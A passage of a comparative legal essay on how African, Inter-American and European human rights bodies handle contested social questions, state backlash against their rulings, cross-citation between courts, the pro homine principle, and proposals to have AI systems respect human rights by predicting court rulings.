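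The Commission itself later cited African values when it refused observer status to Alternative Côte d'Ivoire, Human Rights First Rwanda and Synergía – Initiatives for Human Rights at its October 2022 session. According to its *Final Communiqué of the 73rd Ordinary Session* (2022), it refused because sexual orientation was "not an expressly recognized right or freedom" in the Charter and was "contrary to the virtues of African values". At the opening of the session, The Gambia's chief justice, Hassan Jallow, recalled helping to draft the Charter and said that Senegal's then president, Léopold Sédar Senghor, had urged the drafters to draw on Africa's "beautiful and positive tradition".

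Neither reason is persuasive. An organisation that documents the murder of gay men is defending the right to life, which the Charter expressly guarantees to every human being. The Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa, a non-governmental organisation in Banjul, also sees a contradiction with the Commission's earlier work. It cites Resolution 275 and the Commission's 2006 remark on sexual orientation and discrimination.

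The appeal to African values also fits badly with *Media Rights Agenda*. Under that decision's reading of Article 27(2), values cannot justify a restriction by themselves. The Commission would have had to show that excluding these groups was necessary to protect morality or another listed interest, and its communiqué contains no such reasoning. The Commission could reply that observer status is a privilege and not a Charter right, but it would still need a good reason for denying that privilege to organisations because of the people they defend.

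It is also disputed whether the value in question is traditional. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, accepts in *The African Union and the question of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender* that the Council's position reflects the dominant view among member states, but criticises that position as selective about rights. Ibrahim (2015) argues in *LGBT rights in Africa and the discursive role of international human rights* that precolonial African societies expressed non-heterosexuality in diverse ways. If so, the Council was defending the present view of most governments, which may differ from older African traditions.

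The Commission is not known to have restored the Coalition's status or accepted a similar group since 2022. It rejected five more applications at its 77th session in late 2023. Makunya's *ACHPR 77* describes the reason as an unclear "new" requirement, and there is no indication that the requirement concerned sexual orientation. In May 2026 the Commission admitted eight organisations, bringing the total to 600, according to The Alkamba Times.

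### Mali's family code

Three months before the Commission withdrew the Coalition's status, the African Court rejected a government's appeal to tradition. The case concerned the family code that Mali's parliament adopted in December 2011. Parliament had adopted an earlier version in August 2009, after wide public consultation, which gave men and women equal shares of an inheritance. Mass protests led by Islamic organisations stopped that version from becoming law, and Mali rewrote it.

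IHRDA and a Malian women's rights association challenged the new code in *APDF and IHRDA v Mali* (2018). They objected mainly to three sets of rules:

- **Age.** Men could marry at 18 and women at 16, and officials could allow girls to marry at 15. The Maputo Protocol sets the minimum for women at 18.
- **Consent.** Civil registrars had to check that both spouses consented, and faced penalties if they did not. Religious ministers could also perform marriages but had no such obligation.
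- **Inheritance.** Religious or customary law applied unless the deceased had chosen otherwise. Under the Islamic rules used in Mali, a woman received half of a man's share, and children born outside marriage inherited only if their parents wished.

Mali argued that the protests had threatened the peace and left it no choice. It also said the law should match "socio-cultural realities", since a code that people ignored would serve no purpose. It claimed that girls were biologically and psychologically ready for marriage at 15. The applicants cited a World Bank survey in which 59.9% of Malian women aged 18 to 22 had married before 18.

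The African Court unanimously found that Mali had violated the Maputo Protocol, the African children's charter and the UN convention on discrimination against women. It also held that Mali had breached its duty to eliminate traditional practices that harm women and children, and ordered the government to amend the code and report back within two years.

Mali's concern about enforcement was reasonable, because a new minimum age will not by itself stop families from arranging early marriages. That concern supports public education, which the Court also told Mali to provide, but not a law that lets officials permit a 15-year-old to marry.

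The judges did not discuss Article 17(3) or the duties in Article 29, so the ruling does not settle how to read them. If duties and traditional values could limit rights on their own, Mali could have argued that its code protected values that much of the community recognised. But Article 18(3) would still have required it to end discrimination against women. If the duties were only moral guidance, Mali's argument would have had no legal force. Article 27(2) would hardly have helped Mali either, because the Protocol sets a fixed age with no exception for morality or custom.

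Both sides in the Malian case could claim to speak for African values. The protesters defended religious and customary rules that many families followed, while the applicants relied on a treaty that African states had written. The applicants said the first code also had considerable support in Mali. The Court could choose between these positions because the Maputo Protocol contains specific rules on marriage and inheritance. The Coalition could cite no comparable clause on sexual orientation, and the Court never ruled on the substance of its dispute.

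Impunity Watch's *African Court on Human And People's Rights Strikes down Mali's Family Code* reported that Mali's government had done little to carry out the judgment and that Muslim groups wanted to keep the existing law.

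## State resistance to rulings on social and moral questions

Mali has done little to carry out the African Court's judgment on its family code, though individuals can still sue it there. Tunisia does not appear to have lost a case in that court about family, sex or religion, but in March 2025 it decided to end direct access for individuals and non-governmental organisations, making it harder for the Court to hear further cases against it.

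Resistance takes three main forms:

- **Criticism.** Officials, judges or scholars argue that a court got the law wrong. A government can do this and still carry out the judgment.
- **Non-compliance.** A state does not do what a judgment requires. It may object on principle, or it may lack the money or the votes in parliament.
- **An attack on the court's authority.** A government tries to leave the court's jurisdiction, cut its powers, control its staff or close it.

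Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch (2018), in *Backlash against International Courts*, classify resistance by its aim. They call it "pushback" when it tries to reverse a development in the law but accepts the court's authority. They call it "backlash" when it challenges that authority and aims to transform or close the court, even if the attempt fails. One of their examples is the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, which the region's governments suspended after it ruled on the land of white farmers in Zimbabwe.

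Criticism is normally pushback, but non-compliance can be pushback or backlash, depending on the reason for it. In *Special Issue* (2018), a companion overview of five case studies, Madsen and colleagues found that pushback was widespread and backlash very rare.

### Why five African states ended direct access

Tunisia was the fifth state to withdraw its declaration under Article 34(6), after the four listed in RFK Human Rights' *Tunisia’s Withdrawal from the African Court of Human and Peoples’ Rights*.

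| State | Notice given | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | February 2016 | A fugitive convicted of genocide had used the declaration to bring a case |
| Tanzania | November 2019 | The Court had disregarded the conditions Tanzania attached to its declaration |
| Benin | March 2020 | The Court had interfered in matters outside its powers, including a commercial dispute |
| Côte d'Ivoire | April 2020 | The Court had undermined national sovereignty and the country's legal order |
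| Tunisia | March 2025 | None |

The African Court's disputes with Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire mainly concerned criminal justice and political power. Prisoners had brought many of the cases against Tanzania. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew the right of individuals and NGOs to bring cases directly to the Court a week after the Court told it to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, who planned to run for president.

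Tunisia gave no official reason for the withdrawal, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025). The most likely explanation is two cases before the African Court. In 2022 the Court ordered Tunisia to repeal decrees that concentrated power in the president's hands. In May 2023 the families of detained opposition figures asked the Court to secure the detainees' release, according to a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch.

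Rwanda's withdrawal came closest to being about a contested moral question, because Victoire Ingabire's challenge to her conviction for minimising the genocide was already pending at the time. The Court ruled in her favour only in November 2017, after the withdrawal, so that judgment cannot have caused it.

All five withdrawals fit the definition of backlash fairly well, since they reduced the Court's power over future cases of every kind. They were limited, though, because the five states remain parties to the Court's protocol and the African Commission can still refer cases against them.

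No state has withdrawn its declaration over marriage or religion, but this is weak evidence that governments would tolerate rulings on such questions, because the Court has heard so few of these cases. Mali, the main example of a state that lost one, has kept its declaration.

### The African Union's pressure on the African Commission

The clearest backlash over a social question came in 2018, when the African Union's Executive Council set a deadline for the Commission to withdraw the Coalition of African Lesbians' observer status. The Council's ministers also said that the Commission's independence was only functional and did not make it independent of the bodies that created it. They warned it against acting as a court of appeal from national courts and asked it to revise its rules on interim measures and urgent appeals to governments.

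The ministers cited African values to justify excluding the Coalition, and the protection of national legal systems to justify the warning about appeals. The complaint about appeals concerned much more than sexuality, since governments also dislike urgent appeals about detained opponents or journalists. Many states agreed about the Coalition, and they used the same decision to seek more control over the Commission generally.

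### A call for deference in South America

In April 2019 the governments of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay signed the *Declaración sobre el Sistema Interamericano de Derechos Humanos* (2019). They reaffirmed their commitment to the American Convention and said they wanted the regional system to work better. They asked the Inter-American Commission and Court to:

- respect states' freedom to secure Convention rights through their own democratic processes;
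- recognise a margin of appreciation;
- take account of political, economic and social realities;
- order proportionate remedies that respect national constitutions.

They also recalled that judgments have effects only for the parties to a case, which is hard to reconcile with conventionality control.

*The Margin of Appreciation in the Americas* (Skewes-Cox, 2019) describes the declaration as a proposal for more autonomy in investigating and prosecuting human rights abuses. The declaration mentions no social question, and three of its signatories, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia, already allowed same-sex couples to marry. Chile followed in 2021 under Sebastián Piñera, whose government had signed the declaration. The Inter-American Court had published OC-24/17, its opinion on same-sex marriage, 15 months before the declaration, and opposition to it may still have influenced some signatories,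 particularly Paraguay.

Civil society groups condemned the declaration as a coordinated effort to weaken human rights protection. Fachin and Nowak, in *The Joint Declaration to the Inter-American System of Human Rights*, argue that the declaration was not backlash. They consider its requests unexceptional and note that Colombia, for example, regularly carried out the system's decisions. Their view is consistent with classifying the declaration as pushback, because the five governments wanted the Court to change its approach and did not threaten to leave.

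### Threats to leave the American Convention

The two states that denounced the Convention did so over criminal justice. Trinidad and Tobago left because petitions to the Inter-American Commission were delaying executions. Venezuela objected, among other things, to a 2012 ruling on the prison conditions of a man convicted over bombings in Caracas.

A third challenge to the Inter-American Court's authority arose from a dispute over migration. In 2014 the Court ruled against the Dominican Republic for expelling people of Haitian descent, some of them Dominican citizens. Weeks later, the country's Constitutional Tribunal held that the state had never validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction, because Congress had not approved the acceptance. The Court still considers the country subject to its jurisdiction.

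Peru has come closest to leaving the Inter-American system recently, mainly over the armed conflict of 1980 to 2000. In June 2025 Congress was considering an amnesty for soldiers, police and members of self-defence committees. DPLF's *Peru abandons democratic and Human Rights principles* (2025) estimated that the amnesty could affect more than 750 cases, 156 of them with final judgments. On 12 June the prime minister, Eduardo Arana, suggested that Peru reconsider its place in the system.

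The Inter-American Court ordered Peru on 24 July not to apply the amnesty bill until the judges had examined it. President Dina Boluarte refused to comply and openly rejected the Court's authority. She said "we will not allow the intervention of the Inter-American Court", according to Digital Journal, and presented the amnesty as justice for people who had risked their lives against terrorism. She signed the bill in August (Human Rights Watch, *Peru Amnesty Bill Signed into Law*, 2025).

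Keiko Fujimori, who became president in July 2026, said during a campaign debate that Peru would leave the Inter-American Court if necessary. Muñoz (2026), in *Keiko Fujimori llega a la presidencia con la Corte IDH como adversaria*, notes that her government programme did not propose leaving. Peru has lost more than 60 cases, and the Court has closed only three of them after full compliance.

Her justice minister, Ernesto Álvarez, denied in August that the cabinet had discussed withdrawal, but he saw a "golden opportunity" to negotiate deep reform with other governments, including a change of officials, according to Panamericana Televisión. Seeking reform is less drastic than leaving, but replacing officials because of their decisions would also be an attack on the institution. In September a former foreign minister, Miguel Ángel Rodríguez Mackay, went further and called for Peru to leave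 the Convention and promote an Andean human rights court with Colombia, Ecuador and Bolivia, according to La Razón's *Excanciller Miguel Ángel Rodríguez Mackay* (2026). Peru does not appear to have given notice of withdrawal by early December.

Other Peruvian politicians want to leave the Convention for different reasons. LatinNews describes a bill by the party Alianza para el Progreso to withdraw so that Peru could restore the death penalty.

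One current dispute involves reproductive rights. On 27 October a prosecutor in Peru closed an investigation into the forced sterilisation of 4,172 people, although he accepted that the facts had the elements of a crime against humanity. He relied on a 2024 law that bars prosecutions for such crimes committed before July 2002. Palomino (2026) reports in *La CIDH pide revertir el archivo de las esterilizaciones forzadas* that the Inter-American Commission has asked Peru to reopen the case and repeal the law. The dispute is over impunity, since nobody argues that the state may sterilise people without their consent.

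### Europe: no partnerships, but few threats to leave

When the European Court decided *Fedotova* in January 2023, 16 of the 46 member states gave same-sex couples no legal status, according to Courthouse News. Later that year the Court ruled against Romania, Bulgaria and Poland for failing to legally recognise same-sex couples. In the Romanian case, brought by 21 couples, the government relied partly on public disapproval. The Court held that none of the government's arguments outweighed the couples' interest in recognition, according to ILGA-Europe's *Romania failed to protect same-sex couples, European court rules*.

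Compliance has been slow. In June 2025 the committee of government representatives that supervises judgments had the Bulgarian and Polish cases on its agenda, according to EIN's *Overview of Rule 9 Submissions* (2025). None of the three states appears to have introduced partnerships since. Their governments have not tried to leave the Court over the issue, so their non-compliance is not a general attack on its authority. Latvia introduced partnerships in 2024 and Lithuanian courts began to recognise them in 2025, in both cases after rulings by the countries' own constitutional courts.

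In September 2025 Slovakia's parliament amended the constitution with 90 votes out of 150, the minimum required. The amendment recognises only two sexes, largely restricts adoption to married couples and bans surrogacy. It also asserts Slovakia's sovereignty over national identity, particularly on "cultural and ethical" matters such as marriage, family and public morality. Prime Minister Robert Fico presented it as a barrier against progressivism and a defence of tradition.

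The sovereignty clause could give Slovak judges a reason to disregard international rulings on these subjects. That would challenge the authority of the European Court and the EU's Court of Justice inside Slovakia, but only in these areas. Slovakia remains a party to the European Convention and a member of the EU, and the clause's effect will depend largely on how Slovak courts apply it.

Poland's institutions have disagreed over whether to recognise same-sex marriages from other EU states. The EU's Court of Justice required recognition but said Poland did not have to introduce same-sex marriage itself. The Constitutional Tribunal nevertheless rejected recognition in July 2026. In *Poland’s top court rejects recognition of same-sex marriages from other EU countries*, Lavers (2026) saw a potential clash with the EU. Opponents of recognition usually cite Article 18 of Poland's constitution,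 which protects marriage as a union of a man and a woman.

By late October the Polish government had brought a registration procedure into force anyway, according to Outright International's *The Reach of the Law* (2026), so Poland did not simply defy the ruling. Hungary also changed course when its parliament voted to repeal provisions affecting LGBTIQ people that the EU court had found unlawful.

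The strongest pressure on the European Court has come from disputes over issues other than social and moral questions. In the early 2010s Britain clashed with the Court over prisoners' votes and the deportation of foreign criminals, and the conflict contributed to the reforms that produced Protocol 15. In 2015 Russia gave its Constitutional Court power to declare European judgments unenforceable. The first two cases under this power involved prisoners' votes and compensation for shareholders of the oil company Yukos. In May 2025 nine European governments complained in an open letter that the Court's case law made it too hard to expel foreign offenders.

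### Do bold rulings cause backlash?

Some lawyers believe that courts provoke these attacks by moving too far ahead of public opinion. An unpopular ruling gives politicians an easy target, and resentment of the ruling may spread to the court itself. Governments then ignore its judgments on other subjects, including torture and unfair trials. If this is right, a court that defers to governments on marriage or abortion protects its ability to help people in other cases.

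Several events fit this account. OC-24/17 gave Fabricio Alvarado a powerful issue in Costa Rica's presidential election. In Europe, the cautious ruling in *Oliari* led Italy to introduce civil unions in 2016, but Romania and Bulgaria have not yet introduced partnerships for same-sex couples, despite the broader duty set out in *Fedotova*.

Social Europe's *Landmark European ruling on LGBT rights* mentions special circumstances in Italy, including pressure from the country's highest courts and public acceptance of same-sex couples. These also made compliance easier, which limits the usefulness of the Italian comparison. Romania might have resisted a cautious judgment just as much.

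Other cases count against the claim:

- Costa Rica's voters rejected Fabricio Alvarado in the run-off, and the country now allows same-sex marriage. No state appears to have denounced the American Convention since OC-24/17.
- Chile complied with the 2001 ruling on *The Last Temptation of Christ* by amending its constitution, although the Court had left it no latitude on religious offence.
- The African Commission had not told any state to recognise same-sex couples when the Executive Council turned on it. It had only let an organisation attend and speak at its sessions.
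- The African Court avoided that dispute in 2017 by declining to give an advisory opinion. The Council issued its ultimatum the following year.
- The European Court has never required Slovakia to open marriage to same-sex couples, and its restraint did not prevent the 2025 amendment.

Whether a ruling threatens people who hold power is a better predictor of backlash. Officials can lose their freedom or their positions when a court orders a state to prosecute soldiers, release an opposition leader or restore a parliament. A marriage ruling may lose a government votes, but it may also give politicians something popular to oppose, so open defiance can be useful to them even when they do not want to leave the court.

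How easily a state can withdraw also matters. An African government can end direct access to the African Court with a single notice that takes effect a year later. A state that left the European Convention would in practice also have to leave the Council of Europe, and would damage its relations with the EU.

This evidence does not prove that courts can issue bold rulings without provoking backlash. They have rarely imposed a major social change on an unwilling state, and judges may have avoided doing so in other cases because they expected resistance. The Inter-American Court's narrow judgment in *Beatriz* could be an example, though the court did not mention expected resistance in its reasoning. If judges moderate their rulings for this reason, their caution partly explains the absence of backlash.

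Like deference, better channels for governments to express disagreement could reduce the risk. Madsen and colleagues suggest that pushback is common partly because many international courts lack adequate ones. European governments were able to negotiate Protocol 15 and argue for more deference while staying in the system. A government that dislikes the African Court's approach has fewer established ways to seek a change, and withdrawing its declaration is quick and easy.

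## Judicial borrowing and the rule of the most favourable norm

The regional courts could settle some of their disagreements without treaty changes. Judges can borrow one another's reasoning, although no regional court has to follow another. They can also apply the pro homine principle, under which they prefer the norm most favourable to the person when several apply. This principle is hard to apply when two people's rights conflict, though it seems to offer a firmer rule than borrowing because it appears to lead to one answer.

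### Which courts cite which

Researchers usually measure borrowing by counting citations. *El uso de precedentes extrasistémicos en el diálogo entre la Corte Interamericana* (Groppi and Lecis Cocco-Ortu, 2018) searched the databases of the European and Inter-American Courts for judgments that mentioned the other system's court or commission anywhere, even in the parties' arguments. *The ECtHR, transregional dialogues and global constitutionalism* (Sandholtz, 2020) counted more strictly, leaving out individual judges' separate opinions. *In someone else's words* (Christensen, 2023) counted the African Court's direct citations of other international courts, excluding courts with overlapping jurisdiction, such as the ECOWAS Court.

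| Study | Judgments | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groppi and Lecis Cocco-Ortu | 337 Inter-American | 1987 to August 2017 | 194 (57.6%) cite the European system |
| Groppi and Lecis Cocco-Ortu | 19,809 European | 1987 to August 2017 | 87 (0.4%) cite the Inter-American system |
| Sandholtz | More than 18,000 European, merits only | To 2015 | 60 cite the Inter-American Court; 16 cite the African Court or Commission |
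| Christensen | 49 African, merits only | 2013 to 2020 | 34 cite an outside court; 133 citations are of the European Court and 49 of the Inter-American Court |

The European Court's low percentage is slightly misleading because the Court decides thousands of repetitive cases, on matters such as slow trials, where a foreign precedent would add little. But even among the 87 judgments that mention Inter-American case law, the Court used it in its own legal reasoning in only 23, according to Groppi and Lecis Cocco-Ortu. In another 43, only the parties, outside interveners or judges writing separately mentioned it. The Inter-American Court used European case law in its own reasoning in 175 judgments.

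The Inter-American Court has not cited the European Court any less as its own case law has grown. Groppi and Lecis Cocco-Ortu link its interest in foreign rulings partly to the region's history of undemocratic government. The European Court relies on consensus among European states, so it has less reason to consult rulings from outside Europe. The judges' education may matter too. Abrusci found in 2019 that 51% of all past and present Inter-American judges had studied outside the Americas, all of them in Europe, while only 6% of European Court judges had studied outside Europe.

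Citation counts can miss influence that has become routine. The African Charter does not mention free legal aid. In a 2015 case brought by a Tanzanian prisoner, the African Court took four factors from European case law to decide when a defendant needs free legal aid: the seriousness of the offence, the possible sentence, the complexity of the case and the defendant's circumstances. Christensen shows that in later cases the judges presented these factors as their own and cited their earlier judgments. The Court cited outside sources less as its own case law grew, then more again when it reached new subjects. Neuman adds in *The External Reception of Inter-American Human Rights Law* that official texts may understate or overstate their reliance on outside sources.

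### Does borrowing bring the courts together?

In a comparative study of the three courts, the French legal scholar Laurence Burgorgue-Larsen argues that they are converging on a kind of common law of human rights. In her view, the regional systems belong to a universal one because all three treaties drew on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Sandholtz argues that the courts see themselves as trustees of a global system and coordinate informally by citing one another, a mechanism the article calls "rudimentary". The courts also cooperate directly. ACtHPR Monitor's *Keep Talking* describes their joint report on their most important cases, first published for 2019.

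Others doubt that this amounts to a dialogue. *The cross references between the European Court of Human Rights*, which covers judgments from 1987 to 2012, warns that scholars often abuse the notion of "judicial dialogue" and support it with a few examples. It found convergence in the case law on several subjects, but no evidence of a true dialogue.

Human rights bodies can reach similar results through different reasoning. Abrusci, in *A Tale of Convergence?*, compared how the regional bodies and the UN Human Rights Committee treat discrimination based on sexual orientation. No two of them had reached opposite results on comparable facts, partly because they had decided so few comparable cases. They also understood discrimination and family differently. Abrusci warned that these differences could lead to open conflict, which soon happened over marriage with OC-24/17.

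One difference concerns mixed motives. In *E.B. v. France* (2008), about a lesbian who wanted to adopt, the European Court said that a refusal based "solely" on sexual orientation would be discrimination. In *Atala Riffo*, the custody case, the Inter-American Court required only that sexual orientation had played some part in the decision. The difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because E.B. won even though the French authorities had also given an acceptable reason for refusing her. A future court could still rely on the word "solely" to reject a claim that would succeed before the Inter-American Court.

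### Borrowing on land and on marriage

In *Endorois*, the African Commission adopted the *Saramaka* rule on consent, although Kenya had never joined the American Convention. Article 60 of the African Charter made this fairly easy, because it requires the African bodies to "draw inspiration from" international law on human and peoples' rights. As Christensen points out, it does not require the state to be bound by that law. The borrowed rule also suited a treaty that already gave rights to peoples, and the Commission had not yet developed its own test for consent. The African Court later used Inter-American judgments to explain the Ogiek's right to culture.

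When the European Court rejected the Inughuit and Sami claims, it could have consulted some of the same case law, because the Inter-American Court had already ruled for the Awas Tingni. Abrusci criticises the European judges for ignoring that case law and looking only at the law of their own member states. Following it would have required them to give up their usual reliance on national law to decide who owns land, a bigger change than the African Commission had to make.

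The European and Inter-American Courts cite each other's work on same-sex couples but disagree on marriage. OC-24/17 cites European judgments holding that same-sex couples can have a family life, but the European Court has never concluded from this that states must let them marry. The European Court was just as selective in *Fedotova*, where it used OC-24/17 only to show a trend. This fits its wider practice, as ACtHPR Monitor notes that the European Court has cited the African Commission mainly to show that a right has broad support beyond Europe.

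Garcia Maia (2023), in *Challenging the Use of External Sources by the Inter-American Court*, argues that the Inter-American Court is open to a charge of "cherry-picking". The Court gives much the same general justification for using a treaty that the state has ratified as for using a document that binds nobody. OC-24/17, for example, relies on UN reports and on the Yogyakarta Principles, a non-binding set of standards on sexual orientation and gender identity.

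Opponents of abortion make a similar complaint. ECLJ, the Christian legal group that argued against the conviction in *E.S.*, objects in *The ECHR cited in support of abortion rights in Inter-American human rights* that Inter-American bodies cite only parts of European abortion judgments and overlook the differences between the treaties.

A court may reasonably accept another court's premise and reject its conclusion if it explains why. OC-24/17 gives its own reasons for requiring states to open marriage to same-sex couples, so its argument does not depend entirely on the European judgments. But those judgments support only the early steps, so a reader who only counted citations would overestimate how far the two courts agree.

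### What the pro homine principle requires

The principle comes mainly from Article 29(b) of the American Convention, which forbids reading the Convention in a way that restricts a right recognised in national law or in "another convention to which one of the said states is a party".

The Inter-American Court applied the rule of the most favourable norm in Advisory Opinion OC-5/85, its 1985 opinion on Costa Rica's journalists. It compared the American Convention's guarantee of free expression with the European Convention's and found the American guarantee more generous. It held that if two treaties apply to the same situation, the rule more favourable to the individual must prevail, so a state could not use restrictions found only in another treaty to limit a right in the American Convention.

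Garcia Maia distinguishes two uses of the principle:

- **Choosing between norms.** If two instruments that apply to the same state regulate the same right, the more protective one prevails.
- **Choosing between readings.** If a provision has more than one possible meaning, the court adopts the one more favourable to the individual. *Atala Riffo* did this when it read sexual orientation into "any other social condition".

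A court choosing between norms can apply an outside norm only if it already binds the state in the case. Garcia Maia bases this requirement on the wording of Article 29(b) and the Inter-American Court's case law, since the drafting records give little guidance. For example, in a 2016 case about forced labour on a Brazilian ranch, Brazil argued that its own law defined forced labour more broadly than international law did, so a breach of Brazilian law was not necessarily a breach of international law. The Court replied that it would apply the more protective national standard. This raised what the Convention required of Brazil but not of other states, such as Peru, so the principle can make the law less uniform even within one region.

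The rule of the most favourable norm does not let the Inter-American Court enforce every treaty a state has signed. In the late 1990s the Inter-American Commission tried to hold states directly responsible for breaking the laws of war, but the Court held that it could use those laws only to interpret the American Convention.

Article 53 of the European Convention is similar to Article 29(b), but expressly refers to agreements to which the state concerned is a party. It stops a government from using the Convention to justify taking away a right it has granted elsewhere, but does not give the European Court power to enforce that right.

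The African Charter has no equally clear rule. Article 60 invites the African bodies to look at other human rights law, and Article 61 lets them consider other treaties, African practices and legal precedents as secondary sources. Neither article requires them to choose the most favourable norm. Article 31 of the Maputo Protocol comes closer, because it preserves a state's national laws and applicable treaties where they are more favourable to women.

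### Can the principle cross regions?

None of these clauses lets a French applicant demand legal gender recognition on the terms of OC-24/17. France is not a party to the American Convention, so that opinion is not among the norms covered by Article 53. Applying the principle between regions would extend it, and that extension needs its own argument.

One argument for applying the most favourable norm across regions relies on universality. If people have rights simply because they are human, it seems arbitrary for their protection to depend on which side of a border they live. But this does not explain why a European state should owe a duty it never accepted in a treaty. Replacing every clause with the most generous one from any region would also make the careful differences in wording between the regional treaties almost pointless.

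A more modest argument uses foreign rulings only to choose between possible readings of a treaty. If the European Convention's words allow two meanings, an Inter-American ruling can show that the more protective one is workable. This argument is much easier to defend, but it helps only after the judges agree that the words allow both meanings. In OC-24/17, Judge Vio Grossi and the majority disagreed about whether the words "men and women" allowed more than one meaning.

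Garcia Maia recommends that the Inter-American Court look for an international consensus before relying on sources that do not bind states. That would make its borrowing less selective, but consensus is hardest to find on the questions where the courts disagree.

The UN's human rights treaties link the three regions more firmly than regional case law does, because many states in all three have ratified them. A national court in Peru or France could treat a more favourable UN norm as binding on its own state. It would then be relying on that norm rather than on another region's case law, and it would still have to decide what the norm means.

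### Why two rights-holders change the problem

If every standard did bind the same state and only one person's rights were at stake, a judge could score each standard by how well it protects that person, and at least one would score highest. This assumes that a single score can capture protection, which is not always true. A quick procedure with a high fee may be better for one applicant and worse for another.

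With two rights-holders, each standard needs two scores. One standard is better than another only if it protects both people at least as well and one of them better. Take three standards:

| Standard | Protection for A | Protection for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

X and Y are both better than Z, so the judge can discard Z. But X is better for A and Y is better for B, and the pro homine principle gives no reason to prefer either. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. A fourth standard that scored 3 for both people would be the best for everyone, but one may not exist.

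Legal gender recognition usually involves only one rights-holder. For an applicant who wants to change a recorded sex, self-declaration is more favourable than a diagnosis requirement, which is more favourable than compulsory surgery. The state's interest in reliable records may justify a limit, but the state does not itself hold human rights. A government could argue that another person's rights are at stake, such as those of a wife who says that recognising her spouse's new gender would change her marriage without her consent. The ranking would then depend on whether she has a right to prevent that change.

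Religious insult involves a speaker and, in the European Court's view, believers with a right to respect for their religious feelings. A rule against all penalties is best for the speaker, but one that allows fines for abusive attacks is better for the believers. Even if the European Court only permits such fines and guarantees believers nothing, Article 53 also preserves rights in national law. Believers can therefore invoke the same principle as the speaker if a country's blasphemy law gives them a right.

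Abortion raises the problem most sharply. A standard that allows abortion to protect a woman's health is more favourable to her than a total ban, but if a foetus also has rights, the ban is more favourable to the foetus. Costa Rica made a similar argument in *Artavia Murillo*, a case about fertility treatment, claiming that its constitution protected life more strongly than the American Convention. The Inter-American Court answered that stronger national protection for one right cannot justify suppressing other rights in the Convention. This limit is sensible, but the Court had to weigh the competing claims to reach it.

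The standards can also favour different parties when someone brings a claim against a community. Suppose an indigenous people owns land collectively, and its customs take away a woman's share if she marries an outsider. The *Awas Tingni* approach treats those customs as a source of ownership, which favours the community, while the equality rules that the African Court applied to Mali's inheritance law favour the woman. Each side can then argue that its preferred rule is the more protective one.

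### Two ways to restore a single ranking

Judges could decide in advance which right matters more. If free expression always came before religious feelings, they would choose the standard that best protected the speaker and consider believers only to break a tie. This would produce a complete ranking, but judges disagree about the order itself. The European judges who upheld the ban on *Das Liebeskonzil* and those who dissented were arguing about which interest should prevail. An absolute order can also have extreme results. If prenatal life always came before a woman's health, a small gain for prenatal life would justify almost any harm to her health.

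Judges can avoid those extremes by giving the rights different weights, as they do when they assess proportionality, but someone has to choose the weights. An instruction to choose the most favourable standard would not have helped the divided judges in *A, B and C*, because they disagreed about how much weight a woman's health and prenatal life should each have.

Another reply is to count only those whom the law recognises as rights-holders. If a foetus has no rights of its own, the standard that best protects the woman ranks first. If believers have no right to be spared insult, the speaker has the only relevant right. This makes the ranking complete again, but only because the judge has already decided the most disputed question, which is whether a foetus has rights or believers have a right to be spared insult.

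The three systems differ on whether communities can hold rights. In a 2016 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court held that indigenous and tribal communities have rights under the American Convention, although companies do not. The African Charter also recognises peoples' rights, but the European Convention does not. In the dispute over the woman's land, a judge who followed the American or African approach would treat both the woman and the community as rights-holders. A judge who followed the European approach might recognise only the woman, unless the community could claim an existing property right under national law.

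## What an AI system would do if told to follow the case law

Only one of the three human rights systems governs a case before a judge in San José, so the judge does not have to choose between them. But an AI system that people use in Lima, Warsaw and Nairobi operates in regions covered by all three. If its developers tell it to respect human rights as courts define them, they also have to decide which court it should follow.

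### Compliance as a prediction

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Under its definition, conduct respects human rights if, and only if, a particular adjudication system would judge that it does. An AI system would need to predict rulings, as a company's lawyers do when they advise on whether a plan is legal, but it would not need a theory of liberty or dignity.

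The process would work roughly like this:

1. The system considers a plan and predicts its effects on people.
2. It estimates how likely the adjudicator would be to find a violation. This depends on which rights are relevant, whether the plan interferes with them and whether the interference is justified.
3. It discards plans that carry too much risk and pursues its user's goals with the rest.
4. The adjudicator decides a small minority of cases itself, and its decisions show whether the predictions were right.

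Telling an AI system to follow the case law turns a vague aspiration into a classification task, which machine learning researchers know how to approach. It also offers a way to handle conflicts between rights, because courts weigh these case by case and the system could learn to imitate how courts do this.

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that states negotiate a new convention and that one adjudication system interpret it, rather than simply giving today's courts this role. The convention would cover only negative rights, which protect people from interference, starting with those that already have wide support, such as the rights to life and property. Later legislation and rulings could override outdated training material and resolve contradictions in it.

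With these safeguards, the disagreement between the Inter-American and European courts does limited damage to the full scheme. A right to marry would probably fall outside it, since marriage requires the state to provide an institution, and a single adjudicator would give a single answer on whatever remained. But states would face the same disagreement when they negotiated the convention. Life and property, the two examples of consensus, are also the rights at issue in the disputes over abortion and indigenous land. Governments can easily agree that a robot must not kill a bystander, but they are much less likely to accept an adjudicator that could decide whether a foetus has a right to life. The drafters could leave such questions out and still prevent many serious harms, but an AI system would then have no guidance on those questions.

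### Training on the rulings that exist

No such convention exists, so a developer might train a system on existing case law instead. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, Verfassungsblog, 2022) calls the case law of existing courts the "most obvious learning source" and uses the European Court as its example. Disagreement between courts is a much bigger problem for this shortcut than for the full scheme.

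Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest giving a human rights violation a very large but finite penalty, which the system weighs against a plan's benefit. If the benefit is *B*, the penalty is *F* and the probability of a violation is *p*, the plan is worth *B − pF*. With a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 100, the system goes ahead whenever *p* is below 10%.

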